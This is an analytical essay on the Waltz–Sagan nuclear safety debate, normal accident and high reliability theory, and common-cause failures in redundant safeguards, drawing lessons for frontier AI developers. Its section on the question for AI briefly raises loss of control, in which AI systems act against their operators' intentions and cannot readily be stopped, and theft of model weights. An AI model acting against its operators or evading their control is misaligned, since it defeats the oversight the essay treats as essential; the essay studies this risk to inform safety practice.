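# Organizational accident theory and rational deterrence optimism: what the nuclear safety debate implies for AI developers

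## What did the two sides disagree about?

The Waltz–Sagan debate is an argument in political science about what happens as more countries acquire nuclear weapons. Kenneth Waltz, a theorist of international relations, held that "more may be better", because countries that can destroy one another take care not to fight. Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford University, replied that "more will be worse", because the armed forces that look after the weapons are large organizations, and large organizations have accidents their leaders do not want. The debate raises the more general question of whether a dangerous technology can still cause a catastrophe when everyone who controls it sincerely wants to avoid one. That question also applies to the companies and governments that build advanced artificial intelligence.

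### Deterrence and what it requires

Waltz (1981) wrote in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* that to deter is to stop someone "from doing something by frightening him". He distinguished this from defence. Fortifications dissuade an attacker because the attack would probably fail, whereas a deterrent dissuades him because the punishment would outweigh his gains even if the attack succeeded. Deterrence therefore requires a second-strike force, meaning nuclear weapons that can survive an enemy's attack and be used to retaliate. Missiles that an enemy could destroy in a single surprise attack would not deter anyone, and might even tempt the enemy to strike first.

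Rational deterrence theory is the view that states avoid attacking a nuclear-armed rival because they fear retaliation. Cimbala (2017), in *Nuclear Proliferation in the Twenty-First Century*, explains that in a crisis each side compares striking first with waiting. Waiting is the better choice so long as the defender has forces that would survive, adequate warning, and a chain of command that would still function after the attack. The theory requires only that leaders care about losing their cities. Deterrence optimists also infer that states will keep their arsenals under safe control, and Sagan criticized this inference.

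In *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, the book he later wrote with Waltz under the title of Waltz's paper, Sagan named three requirements for stable deterrence:

1. A state that already has nuclear weapons must not launch a preventive war while its rival is still arming.
2. Both states must build forces that can survive a first strike and retaliate.
3. Neither arsenal may be prone to accidental or unauthorized use.

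A preventive war is an attack on a weaker country before it grows strong. In mid-1954 a study group of the American Joint Chiefs of Staff briefed President Eisenhower on a report that favoured deliberately bringing on a war with the Soviet Union before the Soviets had enough thermonuclear weapons to threaten the United States. Eisenhower rejected such proposals, but Sagan worried about countries where soldiers rather than civilians would make the choice.

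Sagan thought that meeting the requirement of survivable forces depended as much on standard operating procedures, the fixed routines that let a large organization act without anyone deciding each step afresh, as on hardware such as hardened silos and submarines. His example is the Egyptian air force in June 1967. Egypt had more than twice as many combat aircraft as Israel, and President Nasser had said publicly that Israeli fear of them was a deterrent to war. Egyptian interceptors flew defensive patrols and air bases stood on alert around dawn, when commanders thought an attack most likely, but both routinely ended at 7.30. The Israelis had noticed this and struck at 7.45, when the planes were back on the ground for fuel and the crews were at breakfast. They virtually destroyed the force within hours. The routine had left the air force exposed at that time without anyone in Cairo choosing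 to do so.

The phrase "accidental or unauthorized use" covers several different events. A weapon may go off when no one meant to fire it. Commanders may retaliate against an attack that never happened, because a warning system gave a false alarm. Unauthorized use means that someone with physical control of a weapon fires it without the government's permission. For the person who does it the act may be entirely deliberate, but from the standpoint of the central authorities it is an accident, as the reviewer of the joint book observes in The National Interest's *Waltzing to Armageddon?*

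Some cases fall in between. During the Gulf War of 1991, Saddam Hussein authorized senior officers in advance to fire missiles with chemical and biological warheads at Israel if they believed that Baghdad had suffered a nuclear attack. On 28 January, American aircraft bombed an ammunition bunker outside Basra, causing an explosion so large that the Soviets and the Israelis, who both detected it by satellite, contacted Washington about it. An Iraqi officer who mistook such an explosion for a nuclear attack on Baghdad would have had permission to launch, even though the launch would have been a mistake.

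Waltz had listed his own requirements for a deterrent force in 1981. Part of the force must appear able to survive an attack, the force must not have to fire early on what may be a false alarm in order to survive, and its weapons must not be open to accidental or unauthorized use. The two men therefore agreed that safe control was necessary, but disagreed about whether states would achieve it. Waltz expected new nuclear states to take good care of their weapons because they had "every incentive to do so". Sagan objected that Waltz was treating a prescription for rational states as a prediction about real ones.

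The requirement to prevent accidents and unauthorized use matters most of the three for AI, because anyone who runs something dangerous can lose control of it, even without an enemy. The other two requirements, avoiding preventive war and building survivable forces, deal with problems between armed rivals.

### How the debate unfolded

The International Institute for Strategic Studies in London published Waltz's paper in 1981 as number 171 in its Adelphi Papers series. He counted seven nuclear states, including India and Israel, and expected the number to rise slowly.

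The other half of the debate began in 1984, when the sociologist Charles Perrow published *Normal Accidents*, a book about nuclear power stations, petrochemical plants, oil tankers and similar technologies. Perrow began with the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania and concluded that "The system caused the accident, not the operators" (quoted in *High reliability organizations*, 2019). He defined a normal accident as one that comes from unforeseen interactions of failures in a system that is both complex and tightly coupled, so that one step follows another with little slack for correction. He called such accidents "normal" because they belong to the system, not because they are frequent.

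At about the same time, a group at the University of California, Berkeley, started from the opposite observation, that some hazardous organizations were doing far better than anyone expected. Roberts, in *Advancing Organizational Reliability*, dates the work to the mid-1980s and names herself, Todd La Porte and Gene Rochlin as the group's first members, with Karl Weick joining soon after. According to Bourrier (2011), in *The Legacy of the High Reliability Organization Project*, they observed American air traffic control, the electricity operations of a Californian utility, and flight operations on two nuclear-powered aircraft carriers. They used the term "high reliability organization" for one that runs a hazardous technology with very few serious accidents.

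Sagan applied these lines of work to nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He had some inside experience of the subject, as his *Curriculum Vitae* (2026) lists a year in the mid-1980s as a staff officer in the nuclear and chemical division of the Joint Chiefs' organization. For the book, he searched formerly classified archives and found a history of close calls behind what had looked like an excellent American safety record. A year later he used the argument against Waltz in an article for the journal *International Security*, and a revised version became his half of their joint book.

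The joint book appeared in 1995, and within months the journal *Security Studies* published six review essays on it with a response from Sagan. A second edition in 2002 added India and Pakistan, terrorism and missile defence. The third, in 2012, covered Iraq, Iran, North Korea and proposals to abolish nuclear weapons. Between these two editions, the two men debated a nuclear Iran (in 2007, with Richard Betts) and abolition (in 2010). They published an article together in 2013.

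The book became widely taught at universities. Arms Control Wonk's *Kenneth Waltz* (2009) explains some of its appeal in the classroom but calls the contest completely unfair, because Sagan has to be right just once and Waltz every time. The joke is hard on Waltz, who wrote in 1981 that the use of nuclear weapons was unlikely but always possible, so a single detonation would not by itself refute him. A year without an accident doesn't refute Sagan either, because he claimed that the probability of an accident would be high over time.

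### Two disputes that are easy to confuse

The debate contains two disagreements, which people who cite it often treat as one. The first is between deterrence optimists and organization theorists, who explain behaviour by the routines, limited knowledge and internal conflicts of organizations. They disagree about whether interests determine behaviour, and so whether an observer can conclude that a state will take the precautions it needs because it would suffer terribly from a nuclear accident. The second is between high reliability theorists and normal accident theorists, who disagree about whether good organization can prevent accidents when people are trying hard to prevent them.

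The two debates are easy to confuse because Sagan took the pessimistic side in both and used the same vocabulary for each. According to Bourrier, he was the first to present the Berkeley work and Perrow's as rivals, calling the Berkeley work optimistic and Perrow's pessimistic. He also connected the debates in his argument against Waltz. He reasoned that highly rational organizations might become extremely reliable by adding backup safeguards, learning from error and training their members into a strong safety culture. But he expected much less of all three methods because organizations have only bounded rationality, meaning that they intend to act rationally but have limited information, attention and coordination, and because their members disagree about goals.

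Sagan knew that the Berkeley researchers were not allies of Waltz, though a quick reading of that passage might suggest they were. In *The Limits of Safety* he credits them with the "much more plausible belief" that organizations, with proper design and management, can make up for well-known human frailties. That belief does not imply that a strong motive will produce the design and management. The Berkeley researchers held that reliability requires constant training, redundancy (several safeguards, so that one can fail without an accident), leaders who put safety first, and authority for whoever is closest to the danger. Someone could accept all this and still think Waltz naive, or agree that the organizations they studied were superbly run but side with Perrow about systems that are more complex or leave less time for correction.

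Scholars disagree about how far high reliability theory and normal accident theory conflict. La Porte denied that they competed and described the Berkeley research as a follow-up to Perrow's. Perrow rejected this and suspected the Berkeley researchers of growing too close to the people they studied. Both theories are also narrower than they may sound. Bourrier points out that Perrow's applies to very few accidents, and that Perrow was strict about which ones. The Berkeley group meant the idea of a high reliability organization only for organizations on which society imposes a rule of no failures at all, and they never counted NASA as one. Bourrier thinks later writers have stretched the idea well beyond that. The Berkeley group also picked their cases because the record was already good, so the cases can show that very safe operation of a hazardous technology is possible and what it looks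 like from inside, but not how many organizations that try for it succeed.

The positions in these two disputes imply different remedies. If Waltz was right, it is enough that the people in charge understand what they stand to lose. If the Berkeley researchers were right, an outsider has to look at how the organization is run. If Perrow was right, even the best management is not enough for some systems, and their technology has to be changed or abandoned.

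Another objection, from The National Interest's reviewer, is that Sagan concedes the heart of Waltz's case for deterrence, since he seems to accept the spread of nuclear weapons as long as their owners manage them properly. The reviewer doubts that even good management would be enough, and expects well-armed rivals to test each other's nerve until deterrence fails. This reading of Sagan is largely fair, because he takes the logic of deterrence as given and asks whether real organizations can meet its conditions. That is useful for anyone studying accidents, who can then ask whether the weapons can be controlled safely without settling whether nuclear threats keep the peace.

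### The question for AI

A frontier AI developer is a company or state body that builds the most capable general AI models. It first trains a model by using large numbers of specialized chips to adjust the model's billions of internal numbers, called weights, until it handles text and other data well. Further training shapes how the model answers and acts. The developer's staff, and sometimes outside evaluators, then test it for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer networks or helping someone make a biological weapon. Employees often use the model inside the company before its public release, to write software or run experiments, sometimes as an agent that carries out long tasks with little supervision. Developers usually release a model by selling access to it over the internet, but some publish the weights instead and cannot recall them afterwards.

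Many developers also publish a safety framework, a policy that sets out which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do if they find them. They might promise to tighten security around the weights or delay release. The framework describes what the leadership intends. Sagan and Waltz disagreed about how far an organization's everyday behavior departs from such intentions.

The nuclear categories fit AI only roughly. Unauthorized use has a close counterpart in AI, where a thief or employee may take a model's weights and misuse them. But AI developers also face a possible loss of control, in which AI systems act against their operators' intentions and nobody can readily stop them. This has no close nuclear counterpart, because a warhead may explode at the wrong time but does not pursue a task.

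Allowing for that difference, both disputes also apply to AI developers. The first is whether a developer's own interest in avoiding disaster makes it careful enough when it also has rivals to beat and products to sell. The second is whether good organization can prevent serious accidents when a developer does try hard but its own engineers only partly understand its systems. Both questions apply equally to a government that builds such systems itself or takes charge of a company's.

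## Why did deterrence optimists expect states to manage nuclear weapons safely?

Waltz's case for safe management takes up only a few sentences of *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, in a passage about whether small countries could hide their weapons and still keep control of them. Most of the 1981 paper is about why nuclear states do not fight, and there he argues for the premises. Put in order, the reasoning is:

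1. A nuclear war would cost any country far more than it could gain, and anyone can see this.
2. Leaders do not have to calculate well to act on that knowledge. They only have to be sensitive to costs.
3. A warhead that struck another country by accident could bring retaliation, so careless custody could cost a state as much as a reckless attack.
4. States therefore have every incentive to guard their weapons.
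5. They will therefore guard them well.

Waltz wrote mostly about cost and caution. He inferred what states would do from what they had reason to do, almost without comment, writing that "we do not have to wonder" whether new nuclear states will take good care of their weapons.

### Costs that anyone can see

Waltz thought that states blunder into wars when they expect to win easily or to lose only a little. Britain and France went to war with Russia in 1854 with little information and vague plans because they expected an easy victory. The outcome of a conventional war is also hard to forecast, so a government can convince itself that it will do well. A forecast of nuclear war can be badly wrong without changing the decision, because a leader who cannot tell whether he would lose two cities or ten still has enough reason to stop.

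On this view, rulers need not be clever to keep the nuclear peace. Waltz borrowed the strategist Shai Feldman's idea that Arab leaders, like other rulers, avoided great risks simply because they were "sensitive to costs". He illustrated it with rulers whom Western readers distrusted. Idi Amin of Uganda stopped goading Britain once it seemed British troops might come. Muammar Qaddafi of Libya exchanged commando attacks and air raids with Egypt in July 1977, but kept the fighting limited and let other Arab leaders mediate.

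A ruler can back away from an enemy by giving or withholding an order, but keeping nuclear weapons safe depends on guards, pilots and technicians doing a great many things correctly, mostly when there is no immediate threat. The examples of Amin and Qaddafi are therefore better evidence that deterrence works than that states can control weapons safely.

The National Interest's reviewer doubts even the claim about caution. Soviet policy hardened after the Soviet Union broke the American nuclear monopoly in 1949. In October 1962 the Kennedy administration accepted a showdown over the Soviet missiles in Cuba, although Secretary of State Dean Rusk had said that a crisis could well lead to general war. Neither episode led to nuclear war, so Waltz's premise holds in a weaker form, in which leaders dread nuclear war but will accept some risk of it to get other things they want. Such leaders may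 also accept some risk of accidents, for instance by keeping armed bombers in the air so that they can retaliate quickly.

### Why newcomers would cope

Waltz also had to explain why countries with little money or experience would manage nuclear weapons as well as the first nuclear powers. He thought a small arsenal would be easier to manage. A few weapons are enough to deter, because an attacker has to be sure of destroying all of them. In 1962 the American Tactical Air Command promised to destroy 90 per cent of the missiles in Cuba but would not guarantee the rest. A new nuclear state might deploy ten real weapons and ten dummies and let its neighbours guess at a higher number. Waltz said Americans expected dispersed weapons to be hard to control because they were used to thinking about large arsenals.

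Waltz expected the difficulty of building a bomb to keep out the least competent governments. A weapons programme takes years of steady work, and leaders struggling to stay in power have little attention to spare for it. Any country that succeeds must have trained scientists and engineers, and one that buys its weapons will have to hire technicians to maintain them. Sagan's chapter of their joint book, "More Will Be Worse", gives a reason to doubt that a state able to build a bomb can also make it safe. United Nations inspectors who studied Iraq's bomb design after the Gulf War found that it packed in so much uranium that a rifle bullet might have set the bomb off.

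Waltz argued that every nuclear state had kept control of its forces while they were still crude, even though the United States, the Soviet Union and later China were at their most hostile in those years. He saw no reason why newcomers should find it harder. This is a reasonable comparison because it looks at both groups at the same stage. But it supports Waltz only if the older powers kept control through good management rather than luck, and the close calls that Sagan found in American archives make that uncertain. Sagan also pointed out that the superpowers at first had many hours to check a warning of attack, because bombers had to cross oceans or continents, whereas rivals such as India and Pakistan share a border.

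Waltz suspected that prejudice lay behind much of the worry. Many Westerners, he wrote, seemed to view the people of third-world countries as "lesser breeds without the law", Kipling's phrase. He pointed out that more than a quarter of Egypt's people lived in four cities and more than a quarter of Syria's in three, so neither government could attack a nuclear-armed Israel without risking an enormous loss. He saw no reason why their leaders should mind such a loss less than leaders elsewhere. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks foreigners care less about survival, but it doesn't answer Sagan, who took much of his evidence from American forces. Sagan regarded those forces as a hard test for his own theory because they were highly professional and under firm civilian control.

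### Allies with narrower claims

Other scholars shared Waltz's confidence in deterrence, but mostly for particular countries or regions. In Sagan's summary, Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and William Riker favoured a "selective" spread to non-nuclear countries facing a nuclear-armed adversary. Mearsheimer, whose 1990 article dealt with Europe after the Cold War, thought the world would be safer if Germany, Ukraine and Japan had the bomb. Stephen Van Evera recommended it for Germany, to deter Russia. Feldman and Martin van Creveld made a similar case for the Middle East.

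Waltz opposed a rapid spread of nuclear weapons and thought that American policy should differ from country to country. But he held that his reasoning about deterrence applied to small nuclear powers as much as to large ones, whoever governed them.

That generality makes his position harder to defend on safety. Someone who recommends the bomb for Germany can point to a rich country with a professional army under civilian control, without having to claim that every state would look after its weapons. Bueno de Mesquita and Riker went further on one point, claiming that the chance of a conflict between two countries turning nuclear falls to zero once all countries have the bomb. That would rule out even a mistaken launch, so their claim depends on safe control as well as on fear.

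### From the state's interest to the army's conduct

Sagan agreed that a nuclear accident would be against a state's interest, but the people who handle the weapons may have habits and aims of their own. He noted that political scientists often treat states as rational because doing so gives them a simple way to predict a state's actions from its interests, whether or not the assumption is accurate.

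Waltz expected few errors in carrying out orders because arsenals would be small, staff would be skilled, and soldiers, who dislike uncertainty, might be more careful than civilians. He also expected any failure to stay limited. He thought other countries would avoid frightening a nuclear state, a few explosions would make leaders on all sides more cautious, and a nuclear exchange between small powers would be unlikely to draw in large ones. He could therefore accept that a weapon might one day go off and still favour the slow spread of nuclear weapons. His argument is less reassuring about whether an accident will happen at all.

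Waltz also tended to picture a loss of control over nuclear weapons as a deliberate act. When he considered a nuclear state falling into civil war, he asked whom the rival factions would aim their weapons at. Sagan answered that a firefight at a weapons base could set off a warhead or scatter its plutonium even if no one aimed it at anyone.

Another defence was available in Waltz's *Theory of International Politics* (1979), which Sagan quotes against him. There Waltz argued, without assuming that states are rational, that some do well and the rest either copy them or "fall by the wayside", much as competition weeds out badly run firms. Sensible behaviour could then become normal without anyone being especially wise. Sagan accepted this version but pointed out that a nuclear state falls by the wayside by using its weapons, so competition would improve safety only after the disasters that Waltz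 did not expect.

Waltz put his claim more strongly than before in *Is Nuclear Zero the Best Option?*, a 2010 debate over abolition. The effect of having nuclear weapons, he wrote, "overwhelms the character of the states that possess them". He argued that all new nuclear states had behaved like the old ones, however unstable their governments looked, and that no two nuclear states had ever fought each other. One of his examples was China, which was cautious abroad even during the Cultural Revolution, the decade of political violence that began in 1966.

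Sagan's chapter describes an episode from the same upheaval in China. In October 1966 Marshal Nie Rongzhen had a test missile fired 800 kilometres across the country with a live nuclear warhead. Nie apparently understood the danger, but thought the weapons programme needed a public success to protect it from the radicals. Waltz's evidence concerns only China's caution towards its enemies, which did not stop one of its own officials from taking a serious risk with a warhead for domestic political reasons.

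*Sagan Responds* disputes Waltz's claim that nuclear states never fight. India and Pakistan fought the Kargil War in 1999, a year after both had tested nuclear weapons, and more than a thousand soldiers died. By Sagan's account, Pakistani generals sent troops into Indian-controlled Kashmir because they thought the new arsenal would shield them. Kargil refutes that claim, but not the more careful one in the same Waltz essay, that nuclear states do not launch major conventional attacks. It also counts against Waltz's view that nuclear weapons make their owners cautious, since these generals seem to have become more confident because of theirs.

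Sagan warned that more nuclear states would mean more chances for terrorists to steal or buy a bomb. Waltz, in *Waltz Responds*, replied that few countries wanted the bomb. The number of nuclear states had peaked at ten after the Soviet Union broke up, dropped to seven and then risen to nine. He also called terrorists weak adversaries who could do a fair amount of damage but could not tear a society apart or govern territory. If he was right, there would be fewer arsenals to steal from and less to fear from a theft. He did not explain why an army would guard its weapons as well as its government wished.

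### The trouble with "fuzzy thinking"

Waltz's own account of the superpowers makes it harder to infer how states will behave from their interests. According to his 1981 paper, the United States had nearly 10,000 strategic warheads in 1978. He cited an estimate that 1,000 of them, carried by about six submarines, could destroy some three quarters of Soviet industrial targets, and he thought deterrence required much less than that. By his reasoning, both superpowers had therefore built forces they did not need. In a passage that Sagan quotes, he blamed "decades of fuzzy thinking" and said the explanation lay inside the two countries. In *Nuclear Myths and Political Realities*, Waltz (1990) complained that policy makers had yet to grasp the full implications of nuclear weapons nearly half a century after Hiroshima.

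Sagan turned this against Waltz, arguing that if confusion inside a government can make it spend billions on unnecessary weapons, confusion inside its armed forces can also leave it without protection it needs. Sagan had in mind forces too exposed to survive an attack, but the argument applies equally to locks, guards and warning systems. Arms Control Wonk similarly complains that Waltz leaves out Murphy's Law (whatever can go wrong will) except when he discusses missile defences, which he was sure would not work.

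A defender of Waltz might say that the confusion was about strategy, which is difficult, while the horror of a nuclear explosion is plain to everybody. That supports his premise about costs but not his inference from it, because the two most experienced nuclear powers still acted for decades against what he took to be their interest.

Waltz had given a better answer in 1981. He granted that "human error and folly" might lead a state to buy more weapons than it needed, but argued that the surplus threatened nobody and so gave rivals no reason to match it. That mistake wastes money, whereas a vulnerable force or a stray warhead could lead to the destruction of a country's cities. Perhaps states follow their interests more strictly when a mistake could be fatal, in which case wasteful spending doesn't show that a state is careless with the weapons themselves. Waltz also expected poor states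 to avoid the waste because they could not afford it, and he noted that even Britain and France kept modest forces.

This means Waltz did not contradict himself, but it is less reassuring about accidents. A surplus warhead may not alarm a rival, but somebody still has to store, move and guard it, and Waltz had relied on small numbers to make control easy. Poverty may keep an arsenal small, but, as Sagan observed, it also leaves less money for safety devices. The penalty for carelessness may be terrible, but it comes only if something goes wrong. Until then, a crew that skips a check saves time and suffers no harm, and the government that would suffer from an accident may never hear about the skipped check.

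## Why did organization theorists expect accidents that nobody wanted?

Organization theorists start with the people who look after nuclear weapons, who may think mostly about schedules, budgets and the next inspection even when their government dreads a nuclear explosion. They accept that leaders want safety and that most employees are competent, and they explain accidents by how large organizations gather information, divide up work and assign blame.

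### Routines, narrow measures and rival offices

In his half of *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, Sagan describes how bounded rationality affects behaviour in large organizations. Their members rely on fixed routines, look for problems where experience and training have taught them to look, and often take the first option that seems good enough. They also pursue narrow measures of success and lose sight of the purpose behind them, which is called goal displacement.

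Planning for American bomber bases in the mid-1950s showed all of these habits. The Strategic Air Command, which ran the nuclear bombers, planned to send them in a crisis to overseas bases close to the Soviet Union. Its planners had kept the routines of the Second World War, when nobody had threatened their long-range bomber bases from the air. By the 1950s a surprise Soviet attack could have destroyed the planes on the ground. Air force regulations also pursued a narrow goal, low peacetime cost. They required each base to cluster its facilities to save money on pipes, utilities and roads, which made the bombers easier to destroy.

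Civilian analysts at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, pointed this out, but officers at the Strategic Air Command resisted because they feared that outsiders would interfere in their operations, that Congress would embarrass the air force and that their units would lose confidence. The analysts got the plans changed only by going around these officers and briefing senior air force leaders.

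Sagan regards such resistance as ordinary, because the parts of an organization have their own goals. Perrow had observed that sales departments quarrel with production departments in every firm, and doctors with administrators in hospitals, because their jobs give them different aims. The officers were protecting their command's independence, which was sensible given their position, but doing so kept the country's bombers exposed, which nobody wanted. The case also gives optimists some support, since outsiders found the fault and got it corrected before any enemy exploited it.

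### Perrow's normal accidents

Bounded rationality explains why organizations make mistakes, but Perrow wanted to explain why small mistakes sometimes grow into disasters. Any large plant has faults in its design, equipment, procedures, operators, supplies or surroundings, and most of them do no harm because something else makes up for them. The danger comes when several faults combine in a way no designer considered.

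His main example was Three Mile Island. On 28 March 1979 the pumps that fed water to the plant's steam generators stopped. Emergency pumps started, but maintenance workers had left valves closed on their pipes, and a paper tag hid one of the lights that would have revealed this. As heat built up in the reactor, a relief valve opened to let off pressure and then failed to close. A light on the control panel went out, and the operators thought this meant the valve had shut, but it showed only that an electrical signal had been sent to shut it. All this took about 15 seconds. Cooling water then escaped through the valve for more than two hours. Meanwhile, the operators cut back the emergency water supply because their gauges suggested that the reactor had too much water. About half the core melted, though little radiation escaped.

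Each failure was minor. The operators did not know that the valve was open, and they had been trained to avoid overfilling the system. We can say what they should have done because we know the valve was open.

Perrow thought accidents were inevitable in systems with two properties. The first is interactive complexity, which means that parts affect one another in ways nobody planned. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) describes the resulting chains of events as "not visible or not immediately comprehensible". The second is tight coupling, which means that steps follow quickly and in a fixed order. Perrow placed industries on a grid with these two properties as its axes.

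| | Simple, predictable interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| **Tight coupling** | Dams | Nuclear power plants |
| **Loose coupling** | Assembly lines | Universities |

A nuclear plant can surprise its operators and leave them no time to work out what is happening. A dam can also fail quickly, but engineers understand how one part of it affects the next. University departments affect one another in ways nobody planned, but there is usually time to sort out a muddle over a course.

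Perrow also thought that such a plant made contradictory demands on its managers. The people on the spot need freedom to investigate and improvise because the system is complex, but they also have to carry out central instructions at once and exactly because it is tightly coupled. He did not believe that one organization could do both.

A technology's place on the grid did not settle what to do about it. Perrow also considered how great a catastrophe it could cause and how costly it would be to do without it, and he recommended three policies:

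- **Tolerate and improve:** chemical plants, air travel, mining, cars.
- **Restrict:** marine shipping and genetic engineering.
- **Abandon:** nuclear power and nuclear weapons.

Perrow put chemical plants in the same corner of his grid as nuclear plants, but he expected smaller catastrophes from them and thought society would find them harder to replace. In December 1984, the year his book appeared, a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Perrow later attributed both this disaster and Chernobyl to managers who had not tried very hard to be safe, rather than to unforeseeable interactions. If he was right, his theory describes a risk that remains even under the best management, and some of the worst industrial accidents happened at organizations that were managed far less well than that.

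### Organizations that seemed to manage it

The Berkeley researchers traced the safety of the organizations they studied to committed leaders, redundancy, a strong safety culture with local authority to act, and learning by trial and error. Large accidents would do too much harm for such organizations to rely on learning from them, so they also rehearse failures that have not yet happened. Sagan's summary of the research in *High reliability organizations* includes this practice.

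Both of the Berkeley group's best-known cases fit this description. When air traffic was heavy, controllers gathered behind a busy colleague to help watch it. Aircraft carriers are strictly hierarchical in most respects, but even a junior member of the deck crew could halt a landing. High reliability researchers often tell of a seaman on the carrier *Carl Vinson* who reported losing a tool on the flight deck, where a jet engine might have sucked it in. The ship diverted its aircraft to bases on land until the crew found the tool, and the next day the seaman's commanders praised him at a ceremony.

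The carriers also suggest an answer to Perrow's puzzle about authority. Karl Weick argued that a shared culture can replace central control, because people who have absorbed the same assumptions will make similar decisions. An organization can then trust them to act without waiting for orders.

Dulac and colleagues, who are safety engineers, object that these systems were neither complex nor tightly coupled in Perrow's sense. The designers of air traffic control divided the sky into sectors, limited the contact between them and kept aircraft far enough apart for a controller to correct a mistake. The researchers watched the carriers in peacetime, when a captain could delay or cancel flights in bad weather and safety rarely conflicted with the mission. La Porte and a co-author had themselves written that people in such organizations worked with "nearly full knowledge of the technical aspects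 of operations". NASA's engineers had nothing close to full knowledge of the space shuttle, which had more than 4,000 components on its most critical lists. At any time, over 3,000 waivers allowed NASA to fly it although engineers had not completely resolved a possible problem.

The same engineers think that Perrow gave up too soon. They agree with him about the drawbacks of backups, but point out that designers can also replace a hazardous material, remove unnecessary complexity or loosen the links between parts. Designers also don't have to foresee every accident, since a ship's lifeboats are useful whatever sinks it. Air traffic control may be safe largely because its designers avoided the complexity and tight links that worried Perrow. This is encouraging for anyone who can redesign a technology, but offers little guidance on how to run one that remains complex and fast.

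### Sagan's political objections

In *The Limits of Safety*, Sagan adopted Perrow's two properties and added conflict inside the organization. He used this conflict to explain why people build such dangerous systems and why they learn so little from running them. In a review of the book, Perrow wrote that Sagan had brought the theory of accidents "much closer to maturity". Sagan also objected to each of the practices the Berkeley researchers admired.

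He doubted that leaders' commitment to safety would determine what happened lower in the organization. Some senior people may put safety first, but others care more about output, the size of their department or their own careers. Dulac and colleagues give an example from NASA. Before the shuttle *Columbia* broke up in 2003, the agency gave its shuttle employees screensavers that counted down to a launch needed to complete the International Space Station, while managers were still telling them that safety came first.

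Sagan argues that a strong culture can make an organization less safe, because members protect its reputation and dismiss outsiders and dissenters. Some will cover up mistakes out of loyalty. Local authority is also risky with nuclear weapons, since officers who can act on their own may be able to launch without permission.

He argues that blame interferes with trial-and-error learning. After an accident, senior managers have an incentive to blame an operator, because this clears them of responsibility and dismissing an operator usually costs less than changing a dangerous procedure. Operators know this, so they keep quiet about incidents whenever they can. Managers then hear of fewer problems than there are and may conclude that all is well.

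The seaman on the *Carl Vinson* is a counterexample, because his commanders rewarded him for admitting a mistake that had disrupted the whole ship. American pilots can also report their own errors, with some protection from penalties, to a confidential system that NASA has run since 1976. Organizations can therefore change the incentives Sagan described, but they have to do it deliberately, and the managers who would have to make the change are often the ones who gain from blaming operators.

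Sagan thought the American military had done better than anyone should reasonably have expected. *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons* quotes the end of his book, where he writes that the problems he found were "not the product of incompetent organizations".

### What a backup is worth

Redundancy looks like the most dependable of the Berkeley group's practices, because its benefit seems to follow from arithmetic. If safeguards fail independently, each once in every 100 times it is needed, two will fail together once in 10,000 times and three once in a million.

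How much protection several safeguards give together depends on whether they fail independently. On 24 June 1982, a British Airways jumbo jet flew into volcanic ash over the Indian Ocean and lost all four engines within minutes. Engineers call this a common-mode failure, in which a single cause defeats several safeguards at once. In *Estimation Techniques for Common Cause Failure Events*, a report for the American nuclear regulator, Kelly and Hemphill (1988) found that such failures, caused by things like design flaws and faulty maintenance, dominate the risk at nuclear plants.

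The usual way to allow for them is the beta-factor model, which Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, describe as perhaps the most common method across industries. It divides a safeguard's failures into those that happen independently and a fraction, beta, that have a shared cause and disable every other safeguard too. In a simple version, if each of *n* safeguards fails with probability *p*, they all fail together with probability

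βp + ((1 − β)p)ⁿ

Suppose that *p*, the chance that a safeguard fails, is 1 in 100 and that 5 per cent of failures have a shared cause. The shared part is 0.05 × 0.01, or 0.0005. The independent part is 0.0095 for each safeguard and 0.0095², or about 0.00009, for two. The chance that both fail is therefore about 0.00059, or 1 in 1,700. A third safeguard nearly eliminates the independent part but leaves the shared part unchanged.

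| Number of safeguards | If all failures are independent | If 5% have a shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| One | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| Two | 1 in 10,000 | about 1 in 1,700 |
| Three | 1 in 1,000,000 | about 1 in 2,000 |

Five per cent is a realistic figure. Rausand and Lundteigen report that an international safety standard uses 1 to 10 per cent for sensors and for the valves and similar devices that they control. At 1 per cent the pair would fail about once in 5,000 times, and at 10 per cent about once in 925. Reducing the shared causes is often more effective than adding a third safeguard. If engineers halved them from 5 to 2.5 per cent, two safeguards would fail together about once in 2,900 times, which is less often than three safeguards would at 5 per cent. Engineers can reduce shared causes by using different designs, keeping the devices apart and giving them to different maintenance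 crews.

The model is pessimistic because it assumes that a shared cause always disables every unit. Kelly and Hemphill tested it on simulated data and found that it sometimes overstated the danger by several orders of magnitude. They considered it valid for two units and adequate for three, but too pessimistic for more. The table therefore shows how far wrong an engineer can go by multiplying small probabilities together, but it does not prove that a tenth safeguard would be worthless.

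Sagan thought that an extra safeguard could do harm, a possibility the beta-factor model leaves out. In his article *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), he warned against the rush to post more guards at American nuclear sites after the attacks of September 2001. He argued that leaders want to be seen doing something after a disaster, even when they do not know what would help. In his book, he adds that departments like redundant systems because they bring in staff and money.

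Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* reproduces his comparison with jet engines. An extra engine can keep an aircraft flying if the others stop, but it can also explode and destroy them. Boeing considered both effects when it gave its 777 two engines rather than three or more. If 5 per cent of each safeguard's failures destroy the whole system, then, using the figures above, a system with two safeguards fails about once in 920 times, far better than with one. With three it fails about once in 670 times, because the third safeguard adds its own chance of destroying the system. Dulac and colleagues describe a similar accident at the Fermi reactor in Michigan in 1966, when a piece of zirconium that engineers had added as a safety feature broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted.

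People also make backups less reliable, because they behave differently when they know a backup exists. Sagan argued that someone who expects a colleague to catch a mistake will check less carefully, which he called social shirking. In *With safety and security, more can be less*, the design researcher Norman (2004) suspects that this happened with NASA's Genesis spacecraft. More than 100 people had reviewed it, but it crashed in 2004, apparently because switches were installed upside down. Sagan also argued that people who feel better protected take more risks. His example is the childproof aspirin bottle, which led to more poisonings because parents stopped putting it away in the medicine cabinet. Norman adds that dedicated workers will bypass a precaution that gets in the way of their work, for instance by propping open a locked door with a waste basket.

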